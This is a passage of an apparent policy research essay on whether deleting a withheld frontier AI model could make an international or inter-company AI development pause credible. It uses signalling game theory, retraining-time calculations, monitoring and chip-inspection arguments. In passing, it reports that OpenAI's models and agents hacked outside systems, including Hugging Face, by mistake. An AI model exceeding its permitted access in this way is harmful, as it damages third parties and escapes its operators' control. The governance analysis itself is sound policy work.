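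The promise had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards because of what a competitor did. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

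In terms of Gan's game, Anthropic had promised to accept the payoff of 0.6 for waiting instead of the 1.0 for racing. Withdrawing that promise is therefore weak evidence of whether it would break a pause that its rivals were keeping. According to Transformer, Anthropic still says it will keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead. Its June proposal was for a pause that others would join. It also announced the change publicly, which gives rivals a warning they would not get from a secret breakout.

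A rival would still find the episode worrying, because Anthropic wrote the promise, decided when circumstances had changed enough to drop it, and needed no outsider's permission. A coordinated pause would presumably also let a party resume work if the others cheated. If each party could decide for itself whether that had happened, a mistaken suspicion might end the pause just as real cheating would. A party that wanted to leave anyway could claim to suspect cheating.

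### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not provide for a pause, but it shows what the companies most likely to take part in one were willing to sign.

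An AI accord that Trump says top tech firms have signed sets out four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Its reported terms include no penalty for breaking it, although the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

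Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Their doubts got some support that same day. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

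The accord's outside audits are its closest equivalent to the monitoring in Gan's game. They could discourage a breakout if the auditors looked for one and told the other parties what they found, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the audited company's own board. A competitor would learn of a breakout only if the company, the government or a whistleblower revealed it. The Chinese government, which is not a party to the accord, would have even less reason to expect a warning.

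Trump also said that day that the US government would not limit the development of AI. Asked about cooperation with China, he replied, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" In Gan's game, however, a country that expects to win more than half of the control in a race gains more from a mutual pause than one that expects half, because it would lose more in a catastrophe. The follower has less reason to pause. If the leader expects 60% of the control, the critical window rises from 6.89 months to 11.15, and the parties can barely sustain a pause. This result assumes that a pause would preserve the leader's advantage, whereas Trump described a race with one winner and no second place. A government that expects to win outright has much less reason to stop, so its rivals have less reason to believe that it will.

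## How could destroying the model make the promise believable?

Deleting a withheld model could make a promise to pause more believable in two ways. It removes the fastest way to break the pause, because the developer can no longer use the model even if it later wants to. It may also signal that the developer intends to keep its promise, if a developer that planned to cheat would have refused to delete the model. Writers on international relations often confused these two mechanisms, commitment and signalling, until Fearon distinguished them in 1997, according to Martin's *International Institutions* (2010).

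Removing a developer's ability to use a model and signaling the developer's intentions can happen separately. If a court orders a developer to destroy a model, the developer can no longer use it but reveals nothing about what it wants. If the developer instead publicly burned a billion dollars in cash, rivals might conclude that it was serious about something, but it would still have the model.

### Taking away the ability

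The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*) that people can gain power over an opponent by irreversibly giving up some of their own choices. He gave the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has to expect a fight.

In one of his examples, the seller of a house knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay at most $16,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, paying more would leave him worse off than walking away. A seller who knows about the bet must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

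This plan can fail because the seller can pay the person who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. A pause that relied on fines or contracts would have the same weakness, since whoever is owed the fine can waive it. Deleting the model avoids this weakness because nobody can release a developer from a deletion it has already carried out.

Deletion has to make a promise of restraint believable, whereas burning a bridge makes a threat to fight believable. In a closer example from Schelling, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes it useful, because neither can rely on the other's word. Deletion applies the same reasoning to the withheld model, destroying it because rivals can't rely on a promise not to use it.

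If A deletes its model, B, the follower in the running example, doesn't have to judge A's character. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, but A's deleted model is still gone if A later changes its policy, chief executive or owner. B can benefit even if A deleted the model reluctantly or hoped to find some other way to cheat.

However, this protection covers only the deleted model, and only until A trains another. B would still want to know whether A intends to do that.

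### A price that only a sincere developer would pay

Employers face a similar problem in hiring. They can't directly observe how productive applicants will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can separate productive applicants from less productive ones, even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as the productive applicants find it easier to get.

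In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the weaker workers *y* and the better ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers skip the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means *y\** is more than 1. The better workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means *y\** is less than 2. Employers can therefore tell the groups apart if *y\** is between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

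The same reasoning applies to a developer that deletes a model. A sincere developer intends to keep the pause, while a cheat intends to break it. Both would like rivals to believe them. Deletion separates them if

cost to a sincere developer < value of being believed < cost to a cheat.

Suppose deletion costs a sincere developer 1 and a cheat 4, and being believed is worth 2 to either. The sincere developer gains 1 by deleting and the cheat would lose 2, so only the sincere one deletes. With the same costs, the result changes if being believed is worth much less or much more:

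| Value of being believed | Sincere developer's gain from deleting | Cheat's gain from deleting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Neither deletes |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | Only the sincere developer deletes |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Both delete, and rivals learn nothing about intentions |

The numbers are illustrative, but there is good reason to expect a cheat to lose more than a sincere developer by deleting the model. A sincere developer wasn't going to use the model during the pause anyway, so it loses only the model's value for safety research, its value after the pause and some protection if rivals cheat. A cheat may lose all of this plus the head start it was counting on. In the example, the shared losses are worth 1 and the head start 3.

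Being believed may also be worth more to a cheat than to a sincere country. With Gan's payoffs, a country whose rival pauses instead of racing gains 1.5 if it pauses too, and 2.2 if it breaks out and nobody responds in time. For deletion to distinguish the two, the sincere country would have to lose less than 1.5 by deleting, and the cheat more than 2.2. Losses of 1 and 4 still meet this condition, but the more decisive a successful breakout would be, the more a cheat will give up to be trusted.

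In practice, some cheats will delete and some sincere developers won't, because B can't know exactly what the model is worth to A. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is sincere, and expects 90% of sincere developers but only 20% of cheats to delete in A's position. If A deletes, B should raise its estimate to 82%. If B had started at 20%, it should end at 53%, which may not be enough to risk its security on.

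Under the same assumptions, if A refuses to delete its model, B should lower its estimate from 50% to 11%. A might have a good reason to keep the model, such as studying its flaws, but once rivals expect sincere developers to delete their models, a developer that doesn't will look like a cheat.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they break their word, such as making a public vow that would anger voters if broken. Or they can sink costs by paying immediately, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

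Deletion both ties A's hands and imposes sunk costs. It ties A's hands by removing a head start that would matter only if A broke out of the pause. The lost research and the model's lost value after the pause are sunk costs, because A bears them even if it keeps its promise. The money A spent on training counts as neither, because it is gone whether or not A deletes the model. A model that took a billion dollars to train may be worth very little now, in which case A would give up little by deleting it.

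Mixed signals may be less reliable than Fearon's pure ones. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also ties a government's hands by improving its chances of winning a war. When he included both effects in one formal model, bluffing became possible. Deleting an AI model could therefore also be a bluff.

The distinction suggests how to make deletion less wasteful. A sincere developer wants to give up as much of its head start as it can while losing as little else as possible. It might finish its most important safety studies before deleting the model, or choose a model that is good at AI research but has little other use. Similarly, in Spence's example, requiring any amount of education between 1 and 2 separates the workers, but the better workers are worse off when the requirement is higher.

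Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender bears over time, and reducible costs are borne upfront but can be offset if the sender keeps its word. He tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country that threatened to go to war over some territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, people found the threat no more believable at a cost of 2 than at no cost, but much more believable at 10. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both 2 and 10.

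These results come from members of the public judging threats, and governments judging a promise might respond differently. Still, the results suggest that deleting a minor model would achieve little. They also suggest adding something refundable, such as a large deposit that A would recover at the end of the pause, since A doesn't get its model back by keeping the pause.

### Reassuring a rival that expects the worst

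Most research on costly signals concerns countries trying to look tough. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that looking peaceful is harder. A country that is willing to fight loses little by making a public threat, because it expects to carry it out. It may even benefit from buying weapons to show its resolve. A peaceful country that disarms becomes more vulnerable to the rival it wants to reassure and to everyone else. It may therefore refuse to send a strong signal, and a hostile country can easily copy a weak one.

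The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more optimistic. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model and test it with these payoffs:

| Outcome for one player | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
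|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

If its partner cooperates, a benign player prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile player prefers to exploit it. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. They play once for smaller stakes and then for the full stakes, so the first round is a chance to build trust.

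Let *t* be the chance that the other player is benign, and let *a* be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's. For the first round to separate the types, benign players must cooperate in it and hostile ones must defect. A benign player that cooperates expects *t*(2*a* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*a*, compared with *ta* if it defects and loses the other's trust. A hostile player that defects expects 2*ta*, compared with *t*(*a* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*a* if it pretends to be benign and betrays the other in the second round. When *t* is below one half, both conditions hold if

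2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If each player thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. At 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%. If the first round's stakes are below the range, hostile players will cooperate to win trust, and if they are above it, benign players won't take the risk.

Deletion differs somewhat because A would give up its model while B might have nothing similar to give up. But suppose B could take a matching risk, and the first step put as much at stake as the pause itself. A sincere A would then take that step only if it saw at least a 25% chance that B was sincere. Below that, A would do better to start with a smaller step, perhaps deleting a weaker withheld model.

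Schelling also recommends small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, both may worry that the other will cheat, but they can safely take turns giving small amounts. In a pause, deleting a weaker model might build trust in the same way, but it does little to slow a breakout while the strongest model remains.

In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that benign players were best able to identify each other at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But players cooperated much less often than he predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder. Real rivals might therefore need more than one deletion, even if they choose the AI model well.

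All this assumes that some developers or governments are benign in Kydd's sense. In Gan's game, no country is benign, because each would rather advance while its rival pauses than join a mutual pause. Deletion could still help such countries by taking away their ability to use the model, but it couldn't reveal good intentions, because they have none.

### When deletion reveals nothing, or the opposite

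Deletion can fail to make the promise believable simply because the model isn't worth much. If A has a better one nearly ready, or the withheld model is badly flawed, the losses from deletion might fall from 1 and 4 to 0.2 and 0.5. Both are below 2, so a cheat would delete it as readily as a sincere developer. Rivals would suspect this if OpenAI deleted Astra 6.1, which failed the company's own safety tests. A model too unreliable to sell might still be excellent at AI research, but rivals would need evidence of that before they counted its deletion as a sacrifice.

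A more troubling failure occurs if a sincere developer values the model more than a cheat does. A sincere developer may want to keep the model for the kind of safety research that Alaga and Schuett propose. A developer that cares about model welfare, or has promised to preserve its models, would also lose more by deleting it. A cheat might already have used the model to write code and training data for a successor, and so have little use left for it. If the sincere developer would lose 3 units of value by deleting the model, the cheat would lose 1, and either would gain 2 from being believed, only the cheat will delete. Rivals that took deletion as proof of sincerity would then mistake the cheat for a sincere developer.

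A developer would lose almost nothing by deleting its model if it could secretly keep a copy, or if it expected to be much stronger in a few years. Yoder argues that rising powers are hard to trust because even hostile ones have good reason to cooperate while they are weak. A developer waiting for a new data centre might give up today's model to keep its rivals from reacting, then break the pause once the centre was running.

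What the other side gives up also matters. Yoder notes that an arms control agreement reveals peaceful intentions only if it favours the other side, since a hostile country would also sign one that improved its relative position. If A and B each deleted an equally good model, neither would fall behind the other. Both would be slower to break out of the pause, which is useful, but neither would have revealed much about its intentions.

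B also has to know what A did and why it mattered. Schelling calls a commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. If A had kept the model secret, A could let outsiders test it before deleting it, but the tests might reveal how to build a similar one. *Decoding Intentions*, a study of costly signals in AI policy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of this tension between transparency and security.

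Even with good evidence, B might misread A's motive. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would worry much less if China wanted resources than if it wanted control of shipping. Likewise, A might delete a model because it feared theft, as Anthropic's old policy provided for, or because the model had become a legal liability. If A would have deleted it anyway, B learns nothing about the pause. A could reduce this doubt by offering in advance to delete the model if B took a specified step, and by keeping it if B refused.

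### Shutting down the whole company

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much larger sacrifice. It argues that any leading developer should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. Governments, the post argues, could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because its own product might kill everyone. This is its answer to developers who say that stopping would be pointless because someone else would carry on. At least three companies have said that they might prefer to slow down if their competitors did. If one stopped, the others would have some evidence that coordination was possible.

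The post concedes that a company shutting itself down probably wouldn't produce a coordinated slowdown or sensible regulation by itself, and that no company is likely to do it. The developer would lose nearly everything, so even most sincere developers would refuse. If one did close, that would be strong evidence that its leaders believed their warnings, but much weaker evidence that a pause would hold, because the company would no longer be there to keep one. Deleting the model's weights is a smaller sacrifice and leaves the developer able to take part in the pause.

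Commenters raised several objections that also apply to deletion:

- People might think the company had shut down because it couldn't win the race. This is the problem of the worthless model again, and deletion can largely avoid it if independent tests show that the model was ahead.
- Competitors might exploit the sacrifice. One commenter imagined a rival advertising that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had closed, and inviting people to invest in its own supposedly safer version. Deletion is less exposed to this if the developer waits until rivals have agreed to pause.
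- The US government might demand the weights, chips and research for national security and give them to another company. The weights, at least, would be beyond its reach after a deletion, although the government could still take what was needed to retrain the model. Another commenter thought there was a good chance that it wouldn't intervene.
- Investors might sue. The post answers that fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to risk killing everyone, and that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably makes a shutdown legal. Deletion would destroy much less of the investors' property, but they might still object.

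The post responds to concerns about losing safety research by suggesting that companies' safety work probably isn't reducing the risk much. It suggests that a company could instead spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out. Researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' newer ones. This response works better for deletion than for a shutdown, because a developer that deletes one model keeps its staff and its other models. It is less convincing if the danger appears only in models as strong as the one deleted.

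Some commenters preferred a milder version, in which a company stops building stronger models but keeps selling the ones it has. That would be easier to accept, but customers and competitors might see it as an ordinary business decision. It would also leave any withheld model intact.

### Who has to believe it?

Rival companies are the easiest audience to convince, because their engineers can judge how hard a model would be to rebuild and their executives know the value of having the strongest model. But even a rival that fully believes A may not be free to pause, for example if its investors expect it to overtake A.

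Foreign governments are harder to persuade. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals of reassurance most affected the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. If the same happened among Chinese officials, A's deletion might convince those who already favoured a pause and leave the rest suspecting a trick. But leaders can respond to costly signals, at least when the signals are threats. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve.

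Deletion has one advantage over a political promise, which is that a leader who breaks the pause still can't use the deleted model. Yoder notes that voters are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for being tough, so a public promise to cooperate does little to constrain a leader. A president who broke a pause to get ahead of China might even become more popular.

But A can commit only itself, and China would want to know what the United States could do. Another American company might have a model nearly as good as the one A deleted, in which case the deletion would barely lengthen China's response window, however sincere A was. The US government could also pay or order A to train a replacement. To reassure China, A would probably need the other leading American developers to delete their comparable models too, and the US government to accept that those models were gone.

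Washington might instead regard the model as a national asset and try to stop the deletion. If A deleted it without warning, the government would have no chance to object, but China could reasonably doubt that the United States had agreed to anything. If Washington openly approved the deletion, it would be a much better signal to China, because it would show that the government, as well as the company, was willing to give up the model.

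## How long does deletion bind a developer that can train again?

Even if the US government approved a deletion, an American company could later build a similar model. Deletion leaves a developer with its chips, data, code and staff, so it delays a breakout only by roughly the time it takes to retrain. That time shrinks as the developer gets more chips and better methods, so a deletion binds less the longer a pause lasts.

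### What a developer still has

Most of the work behind a model happens before its final training run. Developers first test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final runs for models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

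Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned what worked could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. The developer that deleted the model is even better placed, because it knows exactly what worked. But the final runs' 10% share of spending doesn't mean that retraining would take 10% of the time. Final runs also tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so they probably accounted for more than 10% of the actual computation.

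In an older breakdown, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Of these, only the energy is permanently lost when a developer deletes the model.

Frontier training runs have become longer and more expensive. Epoch AI found that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. It expected frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023.

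These figures don't give the retraining time of any particular model. A second run might be faster than the first because the developer has more chips and makes fewer mistakes, but the developer would also have to repeat the later stages of training and test the result. Retraining time is therefore an input to the calculations below, which start with the three months in the running example.

### The easier a model is to rebuild, the less its deletion commits

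Suppose again that A needs a 12-month lead to win and has a withheld model that is six months ahead. If A keeps the model, B has six months to detect a breakout and respond. If A deletes it, A must rebuild it before making the other six months of progress, so

B's response window = 6 months + A's retraining time.

If retraining takes three months, B has nine months. The next table applies Gan's payoffs to this example, which is not in Gan's paper. With those payoffs, both sides will pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The last column gives A's chance of completing a breakout before inspectors find it, if both sides buy all the monitoring they are willing to pay for.

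| A's retraining time | B's response window | Findings needed a month | Would both sides pay for it? | A's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A keeps the model) | 6 months | 0.064 | No | 72% |
| Half a month | 6.5 months | 0.059 | No | 70% |
| 1 month | 7 months | 0.055 | Yes | 68% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 0.043 | Yes | 61% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes | 51% |

In this example, deletion makes a pause possible if retraining takes at least about 27 days. It doesn't make B safe, though. Even if retraining takes three months, A's chance of success only falls from 72% to 61%.

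The table also shows a tension in the proposal. If A could rebuild the model in two weeks, A would lose little by deleting it, but B would gain only two more weeks. If rebuilding it would take six months, B would gain much more time, but a sincere A would also lose more, including its protection if B cheated. A could try to make an easily reversed deletion more convincing by also destroying the code and records it used to train the model. But its staff would remember much of what they learned, and A might need the same code for the models it was still allowed to sell.

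### Why the response window shrinks

The window is also shorter if the follower breaks out later in the pause. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace, so research at a given level of capability runs twice as fast after a year. Because capabilities are frozen during the pause, a follower that breaks out later has the same gap to close but more chips, so it catches up with the halted leader sooner and leaves it less time to respond.

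Gan calculates the effect at several points in a proposed 36-month pause:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

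A race is worth 1.0 to each country. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical value of 6.89 months. From then on, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that the pause needs. Gan calls this the agreement clock.

The date is sensitive to the inputs and is not a forecast. The pause would end at month 10.9 either if computing power doubled every three months or if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 31.8. The follower's dependence on the leader matters even more. In the main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, which it can no longer do once it catches up. If that share were 41%, with the follower's own research making up the difference, the pause would last only until month 2.5.

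Gan's assumed growth rate for chips may be too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. This figure measures the chips sold each quarter rather than a country's total stock. Still, slower growth would mean that deletion binds a developer for longer.

Overtaking the halted leader is decisive, as Gan assumes in dating the breakout, only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead. In the simulation, even when the follower cheats from the start of the 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and is the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6.

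### The clock after a deletion

The same approach can show how long a deletion would support a pause, although Gan doesn't make this calculation. Suppose that A's retraining time halves whenever its computing power doubles, and that the other six months of progress always take six months. After *d* months of the pause, B's response window in months is

6 + 3 × 2^(−*d*/6).

The window starts at nine months and shrinks to 7.5 months after six months. After about 10.5 months, it is below 6.89 months, even if neither side has cheated.

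Better training methods would shorten the retraining time too. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Some improvements are much larger. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less computation. The run cost about half a million dollars. Magic compared how well the models predicted text, code and solutions to mathematical problems, so the result doesn't cover the later training that makes a model useful for work. But it suggests that a model that is expensive to build today could be cheap to rebuild a year or two later.

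The next table repeats the calculation for different kinds of progress:

| What improves during the pause | Retraining time halves every | B's window drops below 6.89 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Never |
| Chips, at the rate in *Data Insights* | 9 months | 15.7 months |
| Methods, threefold a year | 7.6 months | 13.2 months |
| Chips, at Gan's rate | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Methods and chips, at Gan's rate | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |

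These dates assume, among other simplifications, that retraining time keeps halving. It can't, because extra chips speed up a training run only to a point. If retraining always took at least a month, B's window would never fall below seven months, and the pause could continue indefinitely. But seven months is only just above the critical window, so with a slightly higher monitoring cost the pause could not last indefinitely.

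The assumption that the other six months of progress always take six months is harder to defend, because extra chips would speed up new research as well as retraining. Gan has a formula for this when two countries are equally capable. If some piece of progress would have taken Δ months at the start of the pause, then *d* months later it takes

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−*d*/12)] months.

A's remaining six months of progress would take 4.4 months after half a year and 3.3 months after a year. Adding the retraining time gives B a window of 5.9 months after half a year and 4.0 months after a year. The window drops below 6.89 months in less than four months, a drop that would take 12.4 months if A had never had a withheld model. On this stricter calculation, deletion undoes only part of the damage that the withheld model does to the pause.

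Both versions also assume that A finishes retraining before it starts on anything new. In practice, its researchers could keep working with the permitted models while it retrained the old one, so the two periods would overlap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining during which the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

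Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to study a different restriction. They found that making developers wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

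Deletion should slow A more than Anthropic's delay would slow Anthropic, because A loses a finished model that is six months better than anything else it can use. Still, if overlapping work reduced the effect of deletion to less than 27 days, B's window would be below 6.89 months from the start, however long retraining took. A could help B judge this by letting outsiders measure how much faster A's researchers worked with the withheld model than without it.

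The shrinking retraining time also weakens deletion as a signal, because a patient cheat would lose little by deleting its model. If the retraining time halves every six months, a cheat that waits a year to break out needs only about three weeks to rebuild the model. In the earlier signalling example, a cheat lost 4 by deleting its model, including 3 for the lost head start. If the head start is worth 1 for each month of retraining, the patient cheat loses only 0.75 for the head start and 1.75 in total. This is less than the 2 it gains from being believed, so it will delete the model too. B would learn that A wasn't planning to break out soon, but not whether A meant to keep the pause.

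### The deleting side's own response window

Deletion also leaves A less time if B cheats. At a constant pace, B would need 18 months to get 12 months ahead of A's withheld model, but only 12 months to get that far ahead of the level at which both sides froze, which is all A has left if it deleted the model. If A can't respond effectively until it has rebuilt the model, it has to discover the breakout three months earlier, within nine months.

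The faster A can retrain, the better it can recover if B cheats, but the less believable A's own promise becomes. More chips speed up both A's retraining and B's progress, so A can't rely on retraining faster to make up for B's gains.

### Limits on chips and inspection of data centres

To keep a deletion useful for longer than these examples allow, the parties would have to stop the retraining time from falling, most directly by limiting how many chips each side has. If A kept the same number of chips and its methods didn't improve, B's window would stay at nine months. If A gave up half its chips and this doubled its retraining time, the window would start at 12 months.

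A limit on how developers use their chips would be easier to introduce but would do less. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move much of that power away from capabilities research. In their illustration, a company cuts this research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and uses more for serving customers and for safety. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough, and would use the year to reach a more durable agreement.

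Such a cap would make it harder for A to retrain its model secretly, because auditors might notice that chips meant for customers were being used for something else. But if A openly broke the pause, it could move all of those chips to training immediately, and only a limit on the chips themselves would slow it down.

Inspectors also have to find a breakout within the time it takes to retrain a deleted model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes much of the necessary inspection. As Gan describes it, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

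Deletion would make the inspectors' job easier, because A would have to begin a breakout with a large training run or with research on weaker models. Without deletion, A could begin by running a finished model that could pass for a permitted one. Deletion and inspection each make up for a weakness in the other, which may be the best reason to combine them.

Better training methods are the hardest part of the problem to control, because researchers can develop them with relatively few chips and inspectors can't count them. Magic's half-million-dollar run would be easy to miss in a large data centre. The parties should therefore plan for retraining time to fall somewhat even if they freeze their chips. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which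 would make the pause more valuable to them. In Gan's main example, this requirement extends the pause from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Deleting a withheld model might help start such a pause, but it would do little to sustain the pause by the end unless the parties also froze their chips and controlled improvements in methods.

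## What does the deleting side lose if its rivals cheat?

If B breaks the pause after A has deleted its withheld model, A must respond with the models it kept or take the time to retrain the better one. The setback may be small or decisive, depending on how soon A discovers the violation and how bad it would be to lose. The deletion may also make B more likely to break the pause, because B has less to fear from a rival that can't restart from a strong position.

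### What a kept model could do after a breakout

The withheld model would be most useful for restarting the race with a lead. In the running example, A's model is six months ahead of the frozen level and would take three months to rebuild. The table shows where A would stand relative to B if both work at the pre-pause pace.

| B has cheated for | If A kept its model | If A deleted it: on the day of discovery | If A deleted it: three months later, once it has rebuilt the model |
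|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months ahead | 1 month behind | 2 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind | Level |
| 6 months | Level | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 9 months | 3 months behind | 9 months behind | 6 months behind |

Once A has rebuilt the model, it is three months behind where it would have been without the deletion, however late it discovered the breakout. Until then, it is six to nine months behind. The larger gap matters most if B can use a brief lead to do something decisive, such as disabling A's data centres.

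A would also want the model for cyber defence, since B's new model might be strong at hacking. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic used the model to find a flaw that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also committed $100 million to help providers of critical infrastructure fix such flaws before attackers could use them, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

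A would keep much of this benefit after a deletion. It could spend the preceding weeks using the model to search for flaws, and the patches would remain. But A couldn't use the deleted model against a new attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). Three months of retraining would be far too slow. However, Wolf was arguing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and against making victims apply to a company for access. A withheld model would help only the defenders A allowed to use it.

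A could learn something about B's new model by studying its own. For example, it could test which defences a model at that level can get past, or how it behaves unsupervised. This would be a rough guide, because B might have trained its model differently. A could save its test results before deleting the model, but they would cover only what its staff had thought to test.

Keeping the model would also give A something to trade. If inspectors caught B early, A could offer to delete its model in return for B deleting whatever it had built, and the two could resume the pause. If A had already deleted the model, it would have to offer something else, such as a limit on its chips. The offer would be worth most soon after the breakout, because after six months B would have a model just as good.

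### The value of waiting

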